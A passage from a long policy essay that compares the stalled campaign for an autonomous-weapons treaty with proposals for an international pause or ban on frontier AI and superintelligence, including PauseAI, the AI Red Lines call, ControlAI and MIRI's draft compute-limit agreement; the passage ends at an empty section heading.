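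Governments paid little attention to killer robots until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012 and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in 2013. That summer Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of extrajudicial killings, presented a report on the subject to the Human Rights Council, and in the autumn governments made their first statements about it in the General Assembly. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) had been making much the same case since 2009, so the sudden increase in attention supports the idea that gatekeeper organisations decide which causes get noticed. Public argument over American drone strikes in the same years may also have helped.

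The CCW held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. It then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal working group that first met in 2017. The group could discuss autonomous weapons and report back, but had no authority to prepare a treaty. Campaigners complained that it was moving too slowly and that its goals were too modest.

By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Thirty CCW states, most of them from the Global South, supported its call for a ban. Austria was the only European Union member among them. In November 2026 the coalition, which now calls itself Stop Killer Robots, published a much higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This count is broader because it includes some states that are merely open to negotiating binding rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short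 of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Old campaigners and new allies

Rosert and Sauer compared the killer-robots campaign with the mine and laser bans to see which parts of the older strategies suited it. (Sauer is a member of ICRAC, so the criticism comes from inside the movement.) They found that coalition-building and lobbying had carried over well. Veterans of the landmine and cluster-munition campaigns planned the strategy and made sure NGOs were present at UN meetings. The campaign briefed diplomats in Geneva and New York, wrote papers on subjects from robotics to the law of war, and lobbied ministries in national capitals. Almost all governments agreed that the UN was discussing autonomous weapons because of civil society. In 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, put autonomous weapons on his disarmament agenda.

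The ICBL could call on organisations that ran clinics and cleared minefields. The new campaign looked for allies among AI researchers, robotics engineers and technology company employees, tens of thousands of whom signed open letters. The Future of Life Institute stayed formally outside the coalition but shared its goals, and it was the driving force behind *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched video about small armed drones that hunt people. Engineers could explain what such machines might do, but they had no injured victims to show ministers.

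The campaign reached the public mostly online. Polls found growing majorities against autonomous weapons in many countries, mainly because people thought letting machines kill crossed a moral line. Rosert and Sauer took this as a sign of rising pressure on governments. But public support for a landmine treaty had not persuaded Russia or India to join one.

### Autonomy is not a kind of weapon

The landmine campaign's arguments carried over less well. Autonomy is harder to define in law than a landmine, because it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and operators can use for only some tasks. A drone that a pilot steers in the morning might choose its own targets in the afternoon without looking any different. A few weapons already worked without human intervention when Rosert and Sauer wrote. They cite the Harpy, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then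 dives into it.

This makes it hard to draw the sharp line that stigmatisation requires, and governments in the CCW spent years looking for one. They debated whether a weapon had to be lethal to count and, for a time, whether machines could have anything like free will. They eventually moved towards a plainer definition from American military doctrine, under which the weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention. Article 36, a British NGO, contributed the idea of "meaningful human control", which Rosert and Sauer consider crucial but still rather fuzzy.

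The campaign's name has both helped and hurt it. "Killer robots" is memorable, and newspapers like to illustrate it with a picture of the Terminator. But it makes the subject sound like science fiction, so opponents could say, as they once had about blinding lasers, that the weapons did not exist and the talks were premature. (Other scholars have studied whether such strong stigma helped or hurt the campaign overall.)

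Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury. Even if these weapons became common, a surgeon could not tell from a bullet wound whether a person had chosen the target. In 2020 the campaign had no photographs of victims or casualty figures to show that there was a crisis.

The legal argument had a different weakness. Campaigners said that machines could not distinguish civilians from soldiers, which would make autonomous weapons indiscriminate, like mines. Unlike mines, however, targeting software might get better at making this distinction. Rosert and Sauer accept that armies could already use some autonomous weapons lawfully in limited circumstances, and add that technical progress might make these weapons at least as lawful as remotely operated ones. A campaign that relies on the machines' current failings would then lose its main argument.

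Critics of autonomous weapons have legal objections that better sensors would not resolve. They say that only a person can judge whether a military gain justifies the expected harm to civilians, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible when a machine kills unlawfully. Their simplest objection is that people must keep control of the weapons they use. But no treaty stated that principle clearly, so the campaign had no firm rule to base its demand on.

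### No champion and too few supporters

By 2019 the campaign was openly considering leaving the CCW, as the ICBL had done. Rosert and Sauer thought this was premature because no state had taken the lead, as Canada had on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, and both of those countries had been fairly quiet. The thirty states that supported a ban were also well short of Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, and the Global South governments among them had not managed to form a coalition with Western ones.

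The cluster-munitions case makes the number of supporting states look less important. Only 25 states supported the declaration that Sweden presented when those talks failed in the CCW, and some people feared that too few would accept Norway's invitation to negotiate elsewhere, but the treaty was finished by 2008. Rosert and Sauer attribute this to the several European middle powers among the supporters and to signs of growing momentum. If they are right, 30 states might have been enough if one of them had invited the others to negotiate outside the CCW, as Norway did.

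### Three proposed changes

Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to argue from human dignity, ask for a different kind of rule and try to change how the CCW takes decisions.

The argument from dignity is that it is wrong to let a machine decide who dies, however accurate it is, because this treats a person as an object. Technical improvements cannot answer that objection, and Rosert and Sauer expected the public to feel it more strongly than a dispute about targeting errors. But dignity is more abstract than a leg lost to a landmine, and a sceptic can ask whether a shell fired by a human gunner respects the dignity of the people it hits.

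Their second suggestion was that the campaign should stop asking for a ban on a category of weapon and instead seek a treaty that would require people to keep meaningful control over the use of force. Such a treaty would not need to list every possible killer robot, and the same rule would apply to a drone, a tank or a ship. The campaign had started to move this way in a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty. Someone would still have to define how much control is meaningful. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an inspector can count landmines in a warehouse but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person approves each strike.

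Rosert and Sauer wanted the campaign to stay in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and press its member states to vote. Those states decide by consensus only out of custom, so a majority could in theory adopt a new protocol. CCW protocols bind only the states that accept them, so a state that voted against the new one could stay out of it. Rosert and Sauer do not explain how supporters would overcome the objections of the states that benefit most from consensus.

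### The case for leaving the CCW

The campaign adopted much of this advice, or reached the same conclusions independently, but its leading member, Human Rights Watch, wanted a different forum. *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which it wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, urged governments to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. The report said that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines threatened human dignity. Its proposed treaty would ban weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and would require states to keep meaningful control over all other autonomous systems.

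By the December 2021 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), more than 70 states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, broadly a mixture of bans and regulations. Diplomats called this a "two-track approach", and even governments that disagreed about details were converging on it. But at the conference, a minority that included Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed a binding protocol. The conference told the expert group only to "consider proposals" and elaborate possible measures by consensus. Switzerland and 15 other states complained that governments were abusing the consensus practice.

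Human Rights Watch cited the 2022 meetings to show how the consensus rule let countries obstruct the talks. In March Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, which it blamed on the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. Governments lost two of the five meeting days and spent the other three in closed, informal sessions. In July Russia and India tried to stop NGOs from commenting on the draft report. Governments also could not agree whether to meet for ten or twenty days the following year.

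States also disagreed on substance. Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia pointed out that machines do not panic. Cuba replied that a capacity for panic might be good in someone deciding whether to kill. Human Rights Watch concluded from exchanges like this that the CCW's members had no common purpose. Some wanted to restrict the weapons, others were promoting them, and they had no deadline to force a decision.

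The report proposed two alternatives to governments. They could hold independent talks, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions, or ask the General Assembly to begin negotiations, as it had for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Either way, the talks would have the main features of the Ottawa Process: a shared aim, voting, a deadline and NGO participation.

The landmine strategy is better suited to finishing a treaty than to restraining the states that matter most. If only states that want a ban take part, they will share a purpose, but the leading developers of autonomous weapons will probably stay away, as the states most attached to mines and nuclear weapons did. Human Rights Watch thought the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was so unlikely to produce anything better that supporters of a ban should go ahead anyway.

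### Majorities in New York

Supporters went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On 1 November 2023, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the votes against, and China and Israel among the abstentions. The full Assembly confirmed the resolution with 152 votes in favour, according to an online forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

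The next resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three opponents. India moved from opposing to abstaining. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained. These countries are on or near Russia's border, and their governments might hesitate to limit a weapon that could help them against a larger army.

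The 2024 resolution also arranged talks in New York that were open to every UN member for the first time (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). This widened the discussion, since only 128 states belong to the CCW. The Assembly left the drafting to the CCW, which it asked in 2025 to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In autumn 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in support of a further resolution (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

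A government could vote for any of the Assembly's first three resolutions without promising to give up a weapon or even to negotiate. Some 160 states were willing to continue discussions, but in November 2026 the coalition counted only 98 that supported binding rules. The Assembly also kept sending the drafting back to Geneva, so its majorities never removed the veto there.

### The 2026 review conference

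The expert group was due to report to the CCW's next review conference, in November 2026. On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards possible treaty talks. This was some progress after more than a decade of argument about definitions. But *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) called the expert group's report heavily watered down. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

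Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding protocol. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such talks. In a video message, he asked delegates for an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

Løvold describes how most of the proposal was lost over the week. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority supported negotiating a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to do it in one year, but by Thursday evening every operative part of the text was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. The majority kept making concessions through the night,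 and the protocol became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.

At about two in the morning, the draft still included an instruction for states to "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. According to JURIST, states will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, while Russia said the laws of war already covered autonomous weapons. Most governments thought those laws were not written for machines that choose targets.

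The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward" and said that consensus had ruled out anything stronger. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, was also positive but admitted that people could view the result less favorably (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Beatrice Fihn, who had led the campaign against nuclear weapons and then founded Lex International, told the Associated Press that governments were putting the problem off for another two years. Thöni has a point that the new mandate at least requires the group to draft something, but any member can still prevent that text from becoming law.

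### Why wide support did not produce a treaty

By 2026 the campaign had corrected much of what Rosert and Sauer had criticised. Its supporters were asking for human control and had roughly tripled in number. The seven states behind the proposal came from Europe, Latin America and the Pacific, giving the campaign the alliance of Western and Global South governments it had lacked in 2020. They still could not get the word "negotiate" into the final document. Poor framing may have slowed the campaign in its early years, but by the end the immediate obstacle was a veto used by states that wanted more freedom to develop the weapons.

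Majority voting in the CCW is the only remedy that hasn't been tried. Under the rules Canada used for landmines, passing a proposal would take two-thirds of the CCW's 128 members, or 86 states. The 98 states could therefore have passed the proposal if nearly all of them belong to the convention. In Løvold's account, they made concessions instead. They may have preferred another two years of talks with Russia and the United States to a protocol without them.

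The same custom of deciding by consensus did not prevent the ban on blinding lasers, but armies had little use for those. Autonomous weapons need fewer operators, can keep fighting when an enemy cuts their radio link, and react faster than a person. This difference in military value probably explains the different outcomes better than any difference between the campaigns. One success and one failure are too few to prove it, though, and the great powers were also on much better terms in 1995 than in 2026.

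Delay has hurt the killer-robots campaign more than it would have hurt the ICBL. Mines kept injuring people while diplomats talked, and each new casualty strengthened the case for a ban. A campaign to stop a weapon before anyone uses it has to win before that first use. By November 2026 activists were saying that armed drones able to choose their own targets had already been deployed in a few conflicts, although the Associated Press reported no widespread use. The campaign may soon have the victims and photographs it lacked in 2020, but by then armies will have used the weapons and may be less willing to give them up.

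Pause campaigners face some of the same difficulties, since the capabilities they want to stop are at least as hard to define as a category as autonomy is. The killer-robots campaign got around this problem by calling for a rule requiring human control, but pause campaigners can't easily copy that approach. Such a rule, like the laser protocol, restricts only how armies use a technology, so engineers can keep improving it.

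Willing states have not yet negotiated a treaty on autonomous weapons among themselves, so the campaign's failure in the CCW does not show that such a treaty would fail. The 98 supporting states make up about half of the UN's members, well past the supposed tipping point, but in a forum that requires consensus they could not bring in the states that objected. Those 98 governments have not yet had to choose between a treaty without the great powers and no treaty. Nobody will know how many of them would sign until one of them invites the others to negotiate, as Canada did in 1996.

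## The case for a treaty begun by willing states

Some supporters of a treaty on advanced AI hope a government will invite willing states to negotiate first, as Canada did for landmines in 1996. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* sets out this view briefly and plainly. The group does not expect any country to stop developing frontier AI (the most capable systems) on its own, because companies and governments both have a lot to gain from being first. It says even politicians who understood the risks might not want to slow their own country's industry.

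PauseAI sees a treaty as one of two ways to get an international pause. It says a few countries often start such a treaty and the rest follow, and that the launch and signing often happen at a summit. Its examples are the bans on blinding lasers and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Campaigners would first have to persuade politicians to open talks, which PauseAI thinks will take public awareness, public support and a sense of responsibility among the politicians. It therefore organises protests and encourages its volunteers to lobby their representatives to draft a treaty.

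The other way is to stop the supply of chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and it relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits onto silicon. PauseAI argues that if any of these three companies paused, the whole AI industry would pause. It wants to lobby the companies and the governments that have leverage over them.

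This overstates what a halt in the supply chain would do. If ASML stopped shipping machines tomorrow, growth would slow, probably by a lot, but TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has, and AI companies could keep training models in existing data centres. Companies in the supply chain are also unlikely to stop voluntarily. The head of Nvidia wants to press ahead with AI at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In practice, this plan depends on the governments of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands.

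### Do the precedents fit?

The laser ban is an odd precedent for a protest movement. The ICRC won it mostly through expert meetings and quiet persuasion, without street protests, and governments agreed to it by consensus, with the United States in favour. PauseAI is right that Sweden started the effort almost alone, but no small group of countries first signed a treaty for others to join.

CFCs are a better match. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and every member of the UN has since joined. But the United States, one of the largest producers, was among the governments pushing for controls, and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, suggests controllable tools for science and medicine as something like a substitute for AI. Investors in general AI may not accept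 that as a fair exchange.

The Mine Ban Treaty fits PauseAI's description best. A group of willing states negotiated it in just over a year while the great powers stayed out. PauseAI mentions it in neither its theory of change nor its *Communication Strategy*, which again cites lasers and CFCs as evidence that countries can ban a technology. Perhaps PauseAI avoids citing the treaty because the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and PauseAI needs every leading AI country to stop.

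### Borrowing and resemblance

There is little evidence that pause groups have learned directly from the ICBL or the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. PauseAI credits neither campaign in its two strategy documents. Other pause groups may well have studied them, but citing a weapons ban shows only that a group finds it encouraging, not that the group copied the campaign's methods.

The strongest link between the two causes is the Future of Life Institute, which organised open letters for both. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC and others, at which ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on autonomous weapons to start that November. Around the same week, Aguirre, who runs the institute, called for a halt to developing the most dangerous AI capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself.

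The institute has taken part in the killer-robots campaign, but its demands on general AI draw little on disarmament treaties. Aguirre asks every country to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for serious harm, and bar firms that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Governments already regulate drug companies and airlines in much the same way, and each country can start without waiting for the others.

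Most of the other similarities could be coincidence. PauseAI has national groups like the ICBL's, but so do many environmental and human rights organisations. Campaigners of all kinds set deadlines and turn up at summits.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The best-known proposal for an AI treaty is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which does not use the word "pause". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, presented it to the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) started it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state or government. They urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

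The organisers gave examples of red lines but did not commit to any, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. One of these would ban weapons that kill without "meaningful human control", a phrase also used in the killer-robots debate. Other examples concern the systems themselves, and the one closest to a pause would forbid developing AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation.

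This openness made it easier to collect signatures. A former president can support red lines in general without saying whether a particular company has crossed one. But norms spread more easily when they are clear and specific, and the signatories put off the hardest decision, where to draw the lines. The campaign against autonomous weapons spent years on that question.

The organisers also chose to write about losing human control rather than centre the message on extinction. One of them explained online that focusing on extinction would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. PauseAI's communication strategy, by contrast, rules out "tactical self-censorship", on the grounds that if every group softened its message, nobody would be left to tell the truth. The two approaches may be complementary, with one group recruiting dignitaries while the other says what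 it fears. But a government that signs a text about human control has not agreed that anyone should stop building more capable AI.

The organisers chose five precedents: the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties, the Montreal Protocol, a UN declaration on human cloning and the High Seas Treaty. The landmine treaty is again missing. A reader objected that the biological weapons treaty was a poor model because it had weak verification and the Soviet Union broke it. The organisers replied that they had asked for enforcement because they knew about this problem, and suggested that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect AI companies.

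Their plan included a "coalition of the willing", perhaps drawn from countries in the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, which would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS. By the end of 2026, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with a member of a civil society group that supports the call, describes the same steps. Starting talks by the deadline is a much smaller goal than the one in the call's own text, which was an agreement with enforcement by then. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that in late November 2026 Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussions on a framework for AI risks. The signatories will almost certainly not get the agreement they wanted by the end of the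 year.

### ControlAI and the legislators

ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, has a more precise demand, an international ban on developing superintelligence. Miotti had already drafted a treaty while working at the AI company Conjecture. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed limiting how much computation anyone could use to develop a system. States would ban civilian and military systems developed with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and regulate those above 10^21. They would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright. An international agency could lift the cap if it found compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely.

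A computation limit like this avoids a problem that has held up the talks on autonomous weapons, because inspectors can in principle measure computation, whereas autonomy is hard to see. But computation is only a rough guide to what a system can do, because developers find ways to get the same abilities from less of it. Miotti's treaty would therefore have governments review the limit at least once a year. The Mine Ban Treaty did not have to allow for this kind of change, because advances in programming do not make a landmine more dangerous.

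Miotti took some of the draft's principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons, which rely on inspections and include the great powers. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, still uses nuclear weapons as a model. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build an agreement with other countries. Members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence to stop anyone outside the group from developing it. Like PauseAI, he points to Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, but he sees the narrow supply chain as a way to enforce a treaty, not a substitute for one. He says satellites can find large data centres, but warns that monitoring may become impossible within a few years as chips and algorithms improve.

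Miotti's nuclear comparison is weaker than his account of the supply chain. Some people think cooperation with China is unrealistic. Miotti replies that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the non-proliferation treaty came more than twenty years after 1945, and four countries now have nuclear weapons besides the five it recognises. If a single superintelligent system could be catastrophic, as Miotti believes, an AI treaty with that many exceptions would have failed.

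ControlAI's work in Britain is closer to the idea of willing states. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Three days later, in a letter that ControlAI published, more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The signatories, who included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement and to build "a coalition of the willing". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without the government's help.

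By June, Miotti had counted more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who wanted binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Legislators matter, as Senator Leahy showed when he got the American ban on exporting mines through Congress, but those who want to ban superintelligence have so far only proposed it.

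### Counting governments

A pause or a ban on superintelligence would need endorsements from about 64 of the UN's 193 members to reach Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of all states. No government is known to have endorsed either, although a small state could have done so without attracting much notice.

More governments support weaker measures. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with leaders from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. (Aguirre and others reported 22 countries, but that was the number of leaders, two of whom were Finnish.) Four days later, 26 countries had joined, not including the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

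These leaders want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They want governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to each other. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is the proposal closest to a pause, because the states could decide to stop development of a model that had crossed a threshold. But the leaders did not name any thresholds, and they proposed only that states meet when one is crossed.

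This call is also the closest middle powers have come so far to acting together on frontier AI. Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were at the launch, making the group more regionally varied than the ICBL's first government allies. If every state that has signed either this call or the Paris Call of November 2026 had endorsed a pause, there would be at most 30 such states, less than half the supposed tipping point.

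The movement to pause AI may be too young to judge fairly, but PauseAI is now about three and a half years old. When the ICBL was that age, in the spring of 1996, Belgium had banned landmines, and governments that wanted a treaty had begun meeting with campaigners in Geneva.

Concern about AI has grown quickly. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised worries about it, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But these leaders may want different things, including more AI for their own countries.

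### Looking for a champion

A treaty begun by willing states needs a champion state. Canada is an obvious candidate because of the Ottawa Process, and so is Norway, which led the talks on cluster munitions. Both governments signed the Finnish and Norwegian call and, on 9 November 2026, the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them with Bahrain, Finland, France and the Netherlands as the first six governments to sign. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

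The Paris Call commits its signatories to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results, and warn each other about serious incidents. Developers promise to build ways of shutting down their models, even during training, including "pauses". But it sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so no company has to use its shutdown mechanism at any particular point. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other AI companies signed it alongside the governments. Its first sentence calls for advanced AI to be "widely available to all". A government could sign it and still want its own companies to build more powerful models as fast as they can.

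Finland is a less natural champion for a treaty modelled on the landmine ban. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which signed the September call, recently left the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia. They may still be sincere about AI, but they have shown they will give up a humanitarian ban when they think their security requires it.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has said Britain will use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, and has presented the country as an honest broker. A government with real expertise would then lead the talks. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so any agreement there would face the same kind of veto that has held up a treaty on autonomous weapons. A coalition of the willing is useful mainly because it can leave out the states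 that would block a deal. The British lawmakers asked Burnham to build such a coalition and also to use the G20, apparently without noticing that the two approaches could conflict.

Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres used the summit to urge governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The one-year deadline recalls Lloyd Axworthy's challenge in 1996, but Axworthy was a foreign minister who could host the signing himself, and he was speaking to governments that had just declared support for a ban. Guterres cannot sign a treaty or decide which states negotiate one, and he leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall in his successor's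 term.

Guterres, the most prominent advocate of a killer-robots treaty, also asked for less on frontier AI than he wants on weapons. At the Security Council the next day, he again called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). For frontier AI, he wanted common baselines, shared methods of checking risks, and work towards a framework. In September he had spoken of the "responsible pacing" of AI, which might include slowing it down, but he has not asked for a treaty to halt general AI.

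The Bridgetown summit also showed why many developing countries may hesitate to join a pause. Its call to action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of chips so that every country could have some computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A pause would not strictly rule any of this out, because it would apply only to the most capable systems. But governments in poorer countries wanted landmines gone because their own people were stepping on them, whereas many of them fear being left out of AI.

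### What willing states could do alone

If a champion appeared, its treaty would at first cover countries that do little of the most advanced AI development. The landmine precedent is not very reassuring on this point. Supporters can reply that mines lost much of their respectability even though the largest armies stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, but every state that stopped laying mines spared some people from injury, whatever the others did. If twenty countries stopped building AI systems that they were not going to build anyway, the risk that worries PauseAI would hardly change. PauseAI partly concedes this when it says race dynamics rule out a local pause. The same competition would continue between a small group of treaty members and everyone else.

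Willing states do have some leverage. They could bar companies from selling AI services in their markets unless the companies accepted limits, as Aguirre proposes. The European Union is a large market, and the president of the European Commission signed the September call. But a company might accept the lost sales and keep training its models, and the United States could retaliate on its behalf.

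The Netherlands has more direct leverage. Its government already controls exports of ASML's most advanced machines, and it signed both the September call and the Paris Call. So one of the three points where PauseAI hopes to stop the chip supply is in a country that has at least shown interest in cooperation. But the Dutch have used these controls against China under American pressure, and using them against the factories that supply American AI companies would take far more political courage. Taiwan's position is harder still, because it is not a UN member and depends on the United States for its defence.

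The Montreal Protocol shows one way to avoid the problem of going first. It could not take effect until at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Willing states could write a similar treaty for AI that required nobody to stop until countries with most of the world's AI computing power had joined. They would risk little by signing early, and they would have a text ready if an accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing. But such a treaty would restrain nobody until the United States ratified it, and in September 2026 President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

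## The case for an agreement between the great powers first

A rival plan starts with the United States and China, whose signatures such a treaty would still need. They would agree to stop, then persuade or pressure everyone else to join. The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods.

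MIRI's governance team published a full draft agreement in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team argues that if only the cautious countries stopped, the rest would carry on. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

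The two governments would form an Executive Council that acts only when they agree, and either could veto the technical body that runs the inspections. Other powerful states might get seats later. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers. It looked much more like a UN treaty, with a vote for every member in an annual conference and elections for ten of the council's 15 seats. The November draft has a council of two, on the grounds that an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer governments have to consent.

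### What the draft would restrict

The main limit is on the computation used for training. Developers could freely train AI systems with up to 10^22 floating-point operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training. Anything larger would be illegal. Miotti had proposed the same ceiling in 2023, but it was low by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train another like it, although people could keep using existing models.

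Because inspectors can count chips but can't see operations from outside a building, owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed, they perform roughly 8 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks but need about four years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore escape the monitoring of medium-sized runs, but it could hardly finish a banned one.

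Such a limit would soon become less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what now takes 10^24 operations would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, while allowing narrower work such as drug discovery.

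This research ban is the most drastic part of the plan and the hardest to check. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think that could work because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, but they admit that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a quite different kind of AI. Scher (2025) called checking research one of the plan's weak points in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft.

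The restrictions would stay, possibly for decades, until researchers had shown over several years that they could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

### Precedents from the Cold War

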